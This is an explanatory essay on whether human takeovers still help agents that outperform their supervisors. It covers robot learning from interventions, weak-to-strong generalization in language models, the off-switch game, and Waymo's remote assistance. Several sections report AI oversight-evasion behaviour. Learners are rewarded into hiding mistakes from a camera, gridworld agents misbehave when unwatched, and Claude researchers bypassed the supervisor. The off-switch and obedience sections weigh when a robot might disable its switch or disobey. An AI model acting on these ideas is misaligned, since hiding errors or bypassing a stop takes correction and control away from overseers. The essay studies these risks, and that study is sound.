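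Perfect scores should be read cautiously when the number of attempts is small. If a robot's true success rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. A robot that succeeds in only 82% of attempts would still have a 5% chance of scoring 15 out of 15, as SiLRI did with its knot. The success rate that gives the same 5% chance is 97% for 100 out of 100, and 98.8% for 250 out of 250, the longest run that Lei and colleagues report on one task. These longer runs are strong evidence of reliability under the test conditions.

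The conditions were often narrow. In HIL-SERL, the memory card started within a range of 4 cm and 6 degrees. Lei and colleagues point out that HIL-SERL also limited how the robot could turn its wrist and kept the tasks short. When Zhao and colleagues moved the knot just before the robot reached it, a change a person would hardly notice, SiLRI's success rate fell from 100% to 53%. Their robots did better in other cases, succeeding 93% of the time when someone moved the bin. Lei and colleagues report a success rate of about 90% under changed conditions without retraining. Each of the fleet's policies had also learned only one task, whereas a person can quickly switch from phones to stools.

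A faster policy can be less reliable, and the reward determines how much extra speed makes up for additional failures. With HIL-SERL's discounting, a policy that inserted the memory card in 4.8 seconds but failed half the time would earn about 0.12 per attempt, while one that took 8.3 seconds and never failed would earn 0.08. The unreliable policy would score higher, although no factory would accept it. SiLRI gives a reward of 10 for success and −0.05 per step, so saving 20 steps adds as much reward as raising the success rate by 10 percentage points, if one ignores discounting. HIL-SERL's robots became both faster and more reliable than HG-DAgger's. On a harder task, however, a policy could count as "better than the supervisor" because it is faster, despite failing more often, even if nothing went wrong in the training.

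People also still judge whether the robot has succeeded. Lei and colleagues had a person press a key when the robot finished, in every task but one. Zhao and colleagues used a program to recognise success, but even a recogniser with 95% precision made many mistakes once the robot was practising, so the operator corrected its mistakes with a foot pedal and the researchers kept retraining it. The 96-robot run needed no new corrections, but operators still labelled about 24 attempts per minute across the fleet and reset the scene after each one.

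Marking outcomes as successes or failures takes a different skill, however. The operator who packaged only 5 phones out of 20 through the controls could presumably tell a closed box from an open one. Judging an outcome is easier than judging each movement that led to it, as a supervisor must do to time takeovers, and performing the movements is harder still. The operator can still miss faults that the outcome doesn't show. A screw that has gone in crooked can look as tight as a straight one, and if the operator marks both as successes, the reward doesn't train the robot to prefer the straight one.

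## Do language models surpass the weaker supervisors that train them?

A language model trained on a weaker model's answers usually ends up better than the weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) named this effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and used it to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model stands in for the human. It answers every question but never takes control, and the learner trains to match its answers. This is closer to DAgger's labelling than to a takeover, but it directly tests whether a poor supervisor holds back a good learner.

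### How much of the gap the learner recovers

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

1. A small model trains on correct answers to a task and becomes the supervisor.
2. The supervisor answers a new set of questions, making some mistakes.
3. A large model, already trained on a great deal of text, trains on those answers.
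4. A second copy of the large model trains on the correct answers. Its score is the ceiling.

The main measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (learner − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the learner scores 74%, the learner has recovered 14 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, or 70%. This percentage can make a small gain look large. If the supervisor scores 78% instead, a learner that scores 79.4% has also recovered 70%, but it has gained only 1.4 points.

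Learners beat their supervisors in almost every combination of sizes, but the margin varied widely. On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether a text is favourable, the largest learners often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, learners recovered over 40% of the gap when the supervisor was not much smaller than the learner, and almost none with the smallest supervisors. Learners usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, a kind of prediction that companies use to train chatbots.

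Simple changes helped on some tasks. One rewarded the learner for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the supervisor's. With the weakest supervisor and the largest learner, this raised the typical share on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried several modifications, and only a version of this one showed possible signs of helping consistently. In chess, training a series of models, each supervising a slightly larger one, helped.

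*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering almost the whole gap on a task like the chatbot one. Two people spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed methods and ran experiments, reaching 97% in five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also recovered 94% of the gap in checking maths solutions and 47% in checking code. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

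The 97% also depended indirectly on the correct answers. The Claude researchers could submit predictions as often as they liked and see how much of the gap they had recovered, which can only be calculated with an answer key. Someone supervising a model on questions that nobody can answer could not choose the best method this way. Some of the Claude researchers' methods also bypassed the supervisor entirely. In the maths task, one Claude researcher noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the learner to pick it. The human researchers disqualified such entries.

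### Why weak labels can be enough

The usual explanation is that the learner can already do the task and needs the labels only to identify it. Suppose the task is to spot favourable film reviews, and the supervisor misreads sarcasm. From earlier training on millions of reviews, the learner has some representation of favourable reviews that accounts for sarcasm. Most of the supervisor's labels fit that representation, so the learner needs only a small adjustment to start using it. To copy the supervisor exactly, the learner would also have to learn the supervisor's mistakes on sarcastic reviews.

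One finding by Burns and colleagues supports this idea quite well. Larger learners agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones did, although the larger learners had more capacity to reproduce those errors. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), one of several recent attempts at a theory, builds the same idea into a mathematical model by assuming that the learner knows the relevant features before it sees any labels.

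A robot with broad earlier training might likewise need clumsy corrections only to learn what the operator wants. Knowing this would not help a robot that had never learned any form of the task.

### When disagreement means improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that, under certain conditions, the learner improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with it. If error is the average squared distance from the correct answers, then

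learner's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement

where disagreement is the average squared distance between the learner's answers and the supervisor's.

Suppose a learner is estimating the lengths of four parts. It has already learned that they are identical, so it always gives them the same length. The true length is 2 cm, and the supervisor's estimates are 1, 3, 3 and 5 cm. The learner comes closest to those estimates by answering 3 cm each time.

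- The supervisor's error is (1 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 3.
- The learner's error is 1.
- The disagreement is (4 + 0 + 0 + 4) / 4 = 2.

The learner's knowledge removed the errors that varied between identical parts, much as averaging would. But the supervisor overestimates by 1 cm on average, and the learner learned to do the same.

The proof treats each possible set of answers as a point. The learner can reach only some of these points, including the correct answers, and training takes it to the reachable point nearest the supervisor. The line from the learner to the supervisor and the line from the learner to the correct answers therefore meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the correct answers is at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

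The result requires three assumptions. The learner must be able to represent the correct answers. It must also be able to represent any blend of two sets of answers it can give. This holds if training adjusts only the last layer of the network, but not in general if it adjusts every layer. Finally, training must find the learner's closest possible match to the supervisor's answers. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version with extra error terms for a learner that can only approximate the correct answers and has limited data. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to tasks where the learner chooses between categories, and partly relaxes the assumption about blends.

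The theorem applies to a learner that matches its supervisor as closely as it can but not exactly, so it doesn't imply that disagreeing on purpose would help. If the learner can reproduce every label, the disagreement is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any gain, which is consistent with the cap on copying. The cap allows disagreements to help or harm, but the theorem's assumptions ensure that they help on balance.

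### Learning the supervisor's errors

The main objection is that training also rewards the learner for copying the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues accept that, with unlimited data, a learner trained simply on the supervisor's labels should copy the supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap.

The experiments show learners starting to copy their supervisors' errors. In the chatbot task, when the supervisor was much weaker than the learner, the learner's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the performance gap, and about 15 points more on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires knowing the correct answers. Learners also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors. *The Capabilities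 and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in theory and warns against training too long on weak labels.

*Trust Functions* (2026) tries to remove the supervising model's errors before the learner trains. A separate program predicts from the supervising model's internal activity which of its labels are correct, and the learner trains only on those labels. Each learner can then supervise a stronger one, and the gains add up over several rounds. The method can't transfer directly to human supervisors, because nobody can inspect their internal activity in this way. A program could perhaps use other signs of doubt, such as hesitation.

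### Tasks that people already do well

Burns and colleagues also caution that their learners had read large amounts of human writing, including correct answers to these sorts of questions, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out. If a model had worked out something no human knew, that knowledge might be harder to bring out. Such a model would probably also be very good at predicting what people say, so the simplest pattern in a human supervisor's labels might be what that person would answer rather than what is true.

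Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested a task that people do badly, telling which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. Five people were right 60% of the time. A language model reached 80% when it learned from correct labels. Showing it examples that people had labelled did not bring out its full ability, which is unsurprising because only 53.8% of those labels were correct.

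The model also reached 80% without any human labels. It searched for a set of labels that were logically consistent and easy to predict from one another, then learned from those. So the human labels seem to have limited its performance on this task. But when the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, the model did no better than guessing, because it had no information about what they liked. A supervisor still has to supply that kind of information, even if they perform the task badly.

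A model that has the relevant knowledge may still settle on the wrong pattern. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods of this kind on data where some other feature stood out more than the truth. All of them performed worse, and the paper concludes that results from earlier tests on tidier data may have been too optimistic.

### Takeovers with language agents

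Language agents, which use tools over many steps, can drift off course as robots do, and researchers have adapted DAgger for them. Most of this work is on fixing bugs in real software, where an early mistake, such as editing the wrong file, can ruin every later step.

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the learner starts fixing a bug, and a stronger model takes over at a random point and finishes. If the repaired program passes its tests, the learner trains on the stronger model's part of the attempt. One learner with 7 billion parameters ended up solving 20.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, compared with 36.4% for its 32-billion-parameter corrector.

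A larger learner improved from 31.2% to 40.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its corrector. It did better with fewer examples when takeovers were included, reaching 39.0% with 961 takeovers and 961 full demonstrations, compared with 36.0% with 3,000 full demonstrations. Lauffer and colleagues compare this learner with other open models but not with Claude, so the result doesn't show whether it caught up with its corrector.

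*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original DAgger. At each turn, either the learner or a 30-billion-parameter teacher is chosen at random to act, and the teacher supplies the action to copy either way. The teacher takes every turn at the start and about 60% of turns at the end. A 4-billion-parameter learner's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 11.2% to 27.3%, and an 8-billion-parameter learner's rose from 7.7% to 29.8%.

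Both learners probably remained worse than the teacher. The teacher had solved 29% of the 2,338 practice tasks (684), while the learners solved 17% and 19% of 100 other tasks from the same collection. In both studies, the correctors were stronger than the learners from the start, so neither study tests whether a learner can surpass a weaker corrector.

There is less evidence about human correctors. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 400 sessions in which people and an agent shared control of a web browser. They trained models to predict when people would step in, and users then rated the agent 36.8% more useful. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) stores experts' interventions as written knowledge that a browser agent can look up later without being retrained. Neither study was designed to test whether the agent becomes better than the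 people who helped it.

### Answers that a machine can check

In mathematics, a program can compare the learner's final answer with a known correct one. In *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025, presented at a 2026 conference), Lyu, Wang and colleagues first trained a learner to copy corrections and then rewarded it for correct answers. The learner had 7 billion parameters and the supervisor 72 billion.

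The learner attempts a problem, writing code for the calculations. If it gets the answer wrong, the supervisor finds and replaces the first mistaken step, and the learner continues from there. The learner first trains on attempts that end in the correct answer. In the second stage, it practises from the point just before its original mistake. It gets the largest reward for a correct final answer, however it reaches it. Otherwise, it gets a reward of 0.5 for reproducing the supervisor's correction, or 0.1 for a properly formatted step that differs from both the correction and its original mistake.

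The table shows the percentage of problems solved on four sets of competition-style problems.

| Problems | Supervisor | Learner after copying corrections | Learner after rewards for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 32.7 | 26.7 | 38.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 35.3 | 18.7 | 28.7 |
| MATH500 | 77.4 | 73.4 | 82.0 |
| OlymMath | 17.0 | 18.5 | 26.5 |
| Average | 40.6 | 34.3 | 43.8 |

After copying corrections, the learner averaged about 6 points below its supervisor, but after the second stage it was 3 points above. The lead is small, and the comparison favours the learner, which had trained on similar problems while the supervisor had only received instructions. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a lead of 5.3 points amounts to fewer than two problems. On four tests of finding facts by searching, the learner averaged 60.8 to the supervisor's 61.5.

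Lyu and colleagues also tested the learner on problems that it had failed even after five attempts at correction, which therefore provided no successful corrections to copy. The learner solved 17.3% of the maths problems in a set of these held back from training after it had copied corrections on other problems, and 24.3% after the second stage. This shows that the learner could solve some problems of a kind that the supervisor's corrections had not helped it solve. It doesn't prove that the learner knew more mathematics than the supervisor, which might have solved some of them working alone.

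Like a robot rewarded for success, the learner can earn a reward for a solution that its supervisor would not have found. But it has to reach some correct answers to learn from. In the software experiments by Li and colleagues, reinforcement learning without a teacher raised the smaller learner's score only from 11.2% to 11.6%.

A learner can also go past a teacher by exaggerating what the teacher learned. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, start with several copies of one model and improve each by reinforcement learning in maths or coding. These copies then teach the original. For each possible answer, the learner aims for

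log(learner's probability) = log(teacher's) + (λ − 1) × [log(teacher's) − log(original's)]

with the results rescaled to sum to 1. At λ = 1, the learner copies the teacher. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the original gives the correct one a probability of 50% and the teacher 80%. At λ = 1.5, the learner aims for about 89%. With λ above 1, a single learner outperformed all its specialist teachers in maths and coding. The teachers' own improvement came from rewards, however, and the formula would exaggerate a bad habit they had picked up in the same way.

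An automatic check avoids the supervisor's limits but has its own. Lauffer and colleagues found that some attempts passed every software test even though the agent had got stuck repeating itself. These made up only 8.5% of the smaller learner's training examples. Training on all the passing attempts lowered the learner's success rate on SWE-bench Lite, another set of software problems, from 13.3% to 11%, whereas training without the repetitive ones raised it to 17%.

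## Does a human takeover still help when the agent performs better than the human?

A supervisor who performs worse than the agent can still make it safer, as long as the takeovers prevent more failures than they cause. As the agent improves, there are fewer failures to prevent, but the supervisor may keep interrupting good behaviour just as often. If so, takeovers do more harm than good once the agent's failure rate is low enough.

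### The break-even point

Suppose a supervisor catches 70% of the episodes that are going to fail and rescues 80% of those. The supervisor also interrupts 5% of the episodes that would have gone well, and spoils a tenth of the ones interrupted. If the agent alone fails at a rate f, the failure rate with supervision is

f × (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) + (1 − f) × 0.05 × 0.1

The first term covers failures that the supervisor misses or can't rescue, and the second covers good episodes that the supervisor ruins. Supervision would lower an agent's 2% failure rate to about 1.4%, but would raise a 0.5% failure rate to about 0.7%.

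Let c be the share of failing episodes caught, r the share of those rescued, i the share of good episodes interrupted and s the share of those spoiled. Supervision breaks even when f × c × r = (1 − f) × i × s, which gives

break-even failure rate = i × s / (c × r + i × s) = 0.005 / 0.565 ≈ 0.9%

The supervisor's own failure rate doesn't appear in the formula. A supervisor who would fail 5% of the time alone can still help an agent that fails 2% of the time, because the two may fail in different situations.

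| Change in the supervisor | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.88% |
| Rescues every failing episode caught | 0.71% |
| Catches every failing episode | 0.62% |
| Catches and rescues every failing episode | 0.50% |
| Interrupts half as many good episodes | 0.44% |
| Catches half as many failing episodes | 1.75% |

As the agent improves, halving the number of unnecessary takeovers keeps the supervisor useful for longer than perfect detection and perfect rescues combined. When the agent fails 0.5% of the time, only about one takeover in 15 is necessary, so whether the supervisor helps overall depends mostly on how much harm the other 14 do.

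The calculation weights all failures equally. If the failures the supervisor prevents are ten times as bad as the ones the supervisor causes (for example, collisions versus late deliveries), the break-even rate drops to about 0.09%.

### The off-switch game

An agent that performs better than its supervisor might serve the supervisor's interests better by preventing all takeovers. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when this is true.

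In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person, U, it doesn't know exactly. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait while the person either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the person. Its gain from waiting is

Δ = average of [U × chance that the person allows the action] − the larger of (average of U) and 0

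Suppose the robot believes there is an 80% chance that an action is worth 4 and a 20% chance that it is worth −6. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. If the robot instead waits for a person who always chooses correctly, the person will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

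If the person makes the wrong choice 30% of the time, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.7 × 4 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 6 = 1.88, slightly less than acting at once. Waiting is better only if the person errs less than about 27% of the time. This threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good, to about 7% at 95% confidence and to zero at certainty.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derive

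Δ = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × chance of an override

Responsiveness is how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and an override is any choice that goes against the robot's best guess. A toddler pressing buttons at random has a responsiveness of zero, so waiting for their decision can only lose value. With an adult who presses the switch mainly when something is wrong, the gain from responsiveness can outweigh the loss from overrides, especially if the robot is unsure of the action's value.

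The main reply is that the robot may be overconfident. In the earlier example, the action is worth either 4 or −6. If the person errs 15% of the time, a robot that is 95% sure the action is good values acting at 3.5 and waiting for the person at about 3.2, so by its own estimate it should act. But if the true chance is only 80%, acting is worth 2 and waiting about 2.5, so the robot does worse on average by bypassing the person.

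Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so making it doubt everything is no solution. Adding uncertainty reduces that value more when the robot has more actions to choose from. Their game covers only one decision, and the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. They also assume that the robot reasons in this way, which training may not ensure.

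### Disobeying a fallible person

In Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, the person gives an order at every step and the robot decides whether to follow it. The person knows the true reward but sometimes gives a poor order, with bad mistakes less likely than small ones. The robot estimates the reward from all the orders so far. Its autonomy advantage is

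average of [reward for the robot's action − reward for the ordered action]

A robot that always obeys does exactly as well as the person's orders. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of the person does at least as well on average, and that blind obedience is the best policy only if the person never errs. Any one order may be a mistake, but the robot can learn what the person wants from many orders, much as averaging removes a supervisor's inconsistent mistakes. In the long run, it obeys an order only when that order is the best one. The less rational the person is, the more the robot eventually gains from disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what the person wants.

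These results depend on the robot's model of the reward being correct. In simulations where the reward depended on ten features, a robot whose model lacked some of them could do worse than one that simply obeyed. For example, an operator might order a robot arm to slow down because the motor sounds wrong. If the robot's model includes only time and force, it will treat the order as a mistake and carry on at full speed. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient, but it still did better than one that simply obeyed.

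Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether any reward its model allows would justify each order on its own. If there is often no such reward, the robot continues to obey. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually choose which orders to follow but should err on the side of obedience for now.

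The theorem may make disobedience look safer than it is, because it assumes that a person's errors are random. An operator who always orders the robot to push harder on a jammed gear would teach it that pushing is the goal, and the robot would then gain nothing by disobeying.

An agent can refuse an order and still respond to the person who gave it. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of decision, includes a robot ordered to lift a crate heavier than its rated capacity. One of its options is to decline and offer to bring a dolly.

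### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Both models treat the human's error rate as fixed, but people tend to become worse supervisors as the machine gets better. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made the classic argument about industrial control rooms and aircraft. Engineers automate a task because people do it unreliably, then ask those people to monitor the automation and take over in an emergency. The operators lose skill through lack of practice, and they need it most when conditions are unusual. Bainbridge also cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. And if the computer is there because it makes better decisions, the operator has no reliable way to check them.

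In the break-even calculation, inattention lowers c, the share of failures caught. If it also reduces needless interruptions by the same proportion, the break-even rate stays the same and supervision makes less difference, whether it helps or hurts. A supervisor who misses half of the failures but still interrupts needlessly just as often is worse, because the break-even rate doubles to about 1.75%.

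Partially automated cars steer themselves but need a driver who is ready to take over at any moment. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that monotony makes drivers less attentive and that many of them trust the system too much. Even paid supervisors can stop watching. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, federal investigators found that its safety driver had been looking at a phone.

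Drivers also need time to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked people in a driving simulator to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds, and a car at 30 miles per hour covers between 27 and 350 metres in that time. People react faster in an emergency, but a supervisor watching for mistakes has to notice the problem first, without the alert these drivers had.

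### When people have the final say

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyses 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together made decisions. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

The effect of combining people with AI depended on which was better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Presumably, people who know the subject can tell when the AI is wrong, while people who don't will overrule correct answers as well as incorrect ones. Combining the two also tended to hurt performance more in making decisions than in creating content, where MIT Sloan (2024)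 says combinations show much potential.

This is fairly strong evidence against letting a weaker human make the final decision in every case. It is less informative about a supervisor who takes over only when something looks badly wrong, because in most of the experiments people saw the AI's suggestion and then made every decision themselves. The experiments also date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since then, so more tasks are probably now like the fake-review task than the bird task.

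### Cars that crash less often than people

Waymo's driverless taxis are the best-documented case of an agent that does better than the average human at a dangerous task. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. According to Waymo, they had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

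Those are the company's own figures, but outside researchers reached a similar conclusion. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there were very few crashes to count.

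*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than even the latest generation of human-driven vehicles, which have driver-assistance features.

Part of the gap in injuries exists because nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside. They also point out that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A sober, trained safety driver should therefore drive much better than that average.

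The ideal comparison would test the same cars with and without a safety driver. Of Waymo's 89 crashes serious enough to report, 25 happened while a person was supervising. But Waymo publishes only its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the supervised crash rate.

A safety driver who prevented 56% of injury crashes, as in the break-even example (0.7 × 0.8), would prevent about 0.38 per million miles. If the driver also took over needlessly once every 1,000 miles, supervision would reduce injury crashes only if fewer than roughly one in 2,700 of those needless takeovers caused one.

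Even that is probably too generous to the driver. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car might have been the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 driverless crashes. If the driver could prevent only such crashes, and they make up the same share of injury crashes, the limit would be about one needless takeover in 17,000. A good driver might well manage this, though with little margin for error, since most needless takeovers amount to a little braking.

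### From taking the wheel to giving advice

Overall failure rates hide large differences between situations. Suppose 99% of an agent's episodes are ordinary, with a failure rate of 0.3%, and 1% are unusual, with a failure rate of 20%. The overall rate is about 0.5%, low enough that the supervisor in the first example would raise it by watching every episode. But if the same supervisor steps in only during unusual episodes, the overall rate falls to about 0.39%.

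| Supervision | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50% |
| Every episode | 0.72% |
| Unusual episodes only | 0.39% |

This requires some way of recognising the unusual episodes. Driverless taxi companies leave much of that to the car. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's remote staff don't monitor the cars continuously. They answer specific questions from the driving software, which can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

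Remote staff have very little direct control over the cars. Waymo told a US senator that some of its remote staff could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles per hour but had never done so outside training, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on answers from seven companies.

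Advice of this kind removes most of the needless interruptions, and with them most of the harm a weaker supervisor can do, but it leaves nobody to catch a mistake the car doesn't recognise. A signal takes about 0.15 seconds to travel one way between a Waymo car and its US staff. A car at 30 miles per hour moves 2 metres in that time, and the person still has to understand the scene. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, it had already braked by itself. According to NTSB investigators, the remote worker's role was to call 911 afterwards and later direct the car to the kerb.

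### A school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The law required traffic to stop, and the car was the first vehicle to do so. Its software sent remote staff the question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

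Here a human spoiled an episode that had been going well. All seven companies later assured Senator Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but this car had followed it. Whether it should have depends on how reliable the software and the remote worker each were. Suppose the software had estimated a 90% chance that the bus's signals were active, and that remote workers answer such questions correctly 90% of the time. After a worker answered "No", the chance that the signals were active would still be 50%. Waiting would have delayed the car by a few seconds and driving on could have killed a child, so the car should have stayed where it was. A sensible rule would require much more evidence to start a car moving on a person's answer than to stop it.

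A Waymo car can be much safer than people on average and still have a specific weakness where a good supervisor would be valuable. Austin's school district recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses during the 2025 school year. Waymo updated its software, but reports continued, and in November 2026 federal regulators opened a new investigation covering 2,895 cars, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

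The average driver might not be that supervisor. Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning, and Education Week (2026) reports a survey-based estimate that US drivers break school bus laws 42 million times a year. A person whose only job was to look for flashing lights could probably do better than either the average driver or the car. The value of a takeover therefore depends on how the supervisor and the car each perform in the few situations where the supervisor steps in, rather than on their average driving skill.

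Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. Waymo's crash figures already measure their combined safety, because the driverless cars had remote advice available throughout. The combination does well, but the figures don't show whether the remote workers help. Finding out would require knowing how often they step in and how often they are wrong. None of the seven companies would tell Senator Markey's office even how often their remote workers step in.

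## Can takeover remain a safeguard when it no longer teaches?

Takeover can still protect people after the supervisor has nothing left to teach, because stopping an agent takes less skill than correcting it. But the stop has to work, and the supervisor has to recognise when to use it. Training can undermine both conditions, because an agent that loses reward whenever someone takes over learns to avoid takeovers, even justified ones.

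### Teaching, rescuing and stopping

People take over from an agent to teach it a skill, to rescue an episode that is going wrong, or to stop it when they find its aims or effects unacceptable.

| Use of takeover | What the supervisor needs | When it stops being useful |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Acting skill if the agent copies corrections, judging skill if it learns from their timing | The supervisor can't show or recognise anything better |
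| Rescuing | Judging skill to notice trouble in time, and acting skill to get out of it | Needless takeovers do more harm than the rescues prevent |
| Stopping | Judgement about what is acceptable, and a safe way to halt | The supervisor can't tell what the agent is doing, or the stop fails |

Suppose a client uses an investment program that picks shares far better than the client could. The client can still stop it from buying shares in a company they object to. The program's higher returns don't count against this, because the client decides what the money is for. A supervisor can therefore still be useful for stopping an agent after they can no longer teach or rescue it, since teaching and rescuing both depend on how the supervisor compares with the agent at the task. But the client has to know what the program is buying, and that gets harder as its trades become more complicated.

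The agent also needs a safe way to stop. Cutting the power may be safe for a robot arm above a table, but not for a drone in flight. Designers can work out a safe halt in advance so that the supervisor doesn't have to improvise one. Needless stops still count against the safeguard, as in the break-even calculation, but a supervisor may accept many of them to prevent one serious harm.

### Fewer mistakes, or fewer noticed mistakes

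RLIF and several other methods penalise the learner for takeovers. If the supervisor takes over only after noticing a mistake, the chance of a penalty is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the chance that the supervisor notices it. The learner can therefore score better either by making fewer mistakes or by making them harder to notice.

Suppose a robot can insert a part slowly in plain view, or quickly with its gripper partly blocking the camera.

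| | Slow, in plain view | Quick, partly hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a mistake | 5% | 10% |
| Mistakes the supervisor notices | 80% | 20% |
| Attempts with a takeover | 4% | 2% |
| Average score at −1 per takeover | −0.04 | −0.02 |

Training will favour the quick method, although it produces twice as many mistakes. Trial and error is enough to cause this, because hidden mistakes are penalised less. The robot doesn't need to understand the supervisor or plan to deceive anyone.

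*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested how learners behave when no supervisor is present. The learner moved around a small grid, where a shortcut to the goal crossed a cell with a 30-point penalty. The penalty applied only when a supervisor was present, in half the episodes, and the learner could see whether one was there. Both reinforcement learning programs learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent, which was the best choice under that reward.

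*Parenting* (2019) gives the learner no signal when nobody is watching, so unsupervised episodes can't teach it that the shortcut carries no penalty. After training with a supervisor present, the learner behaved as intended in 96 of 100 trials without one and ran into a wall in the other four. Takeover training could likewise leave out any period when nobody was watching. If RLIF gave those periods its usual score of 0, the learner would treat the supervisor's absence as approval.

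### Learners that ignore interruptions

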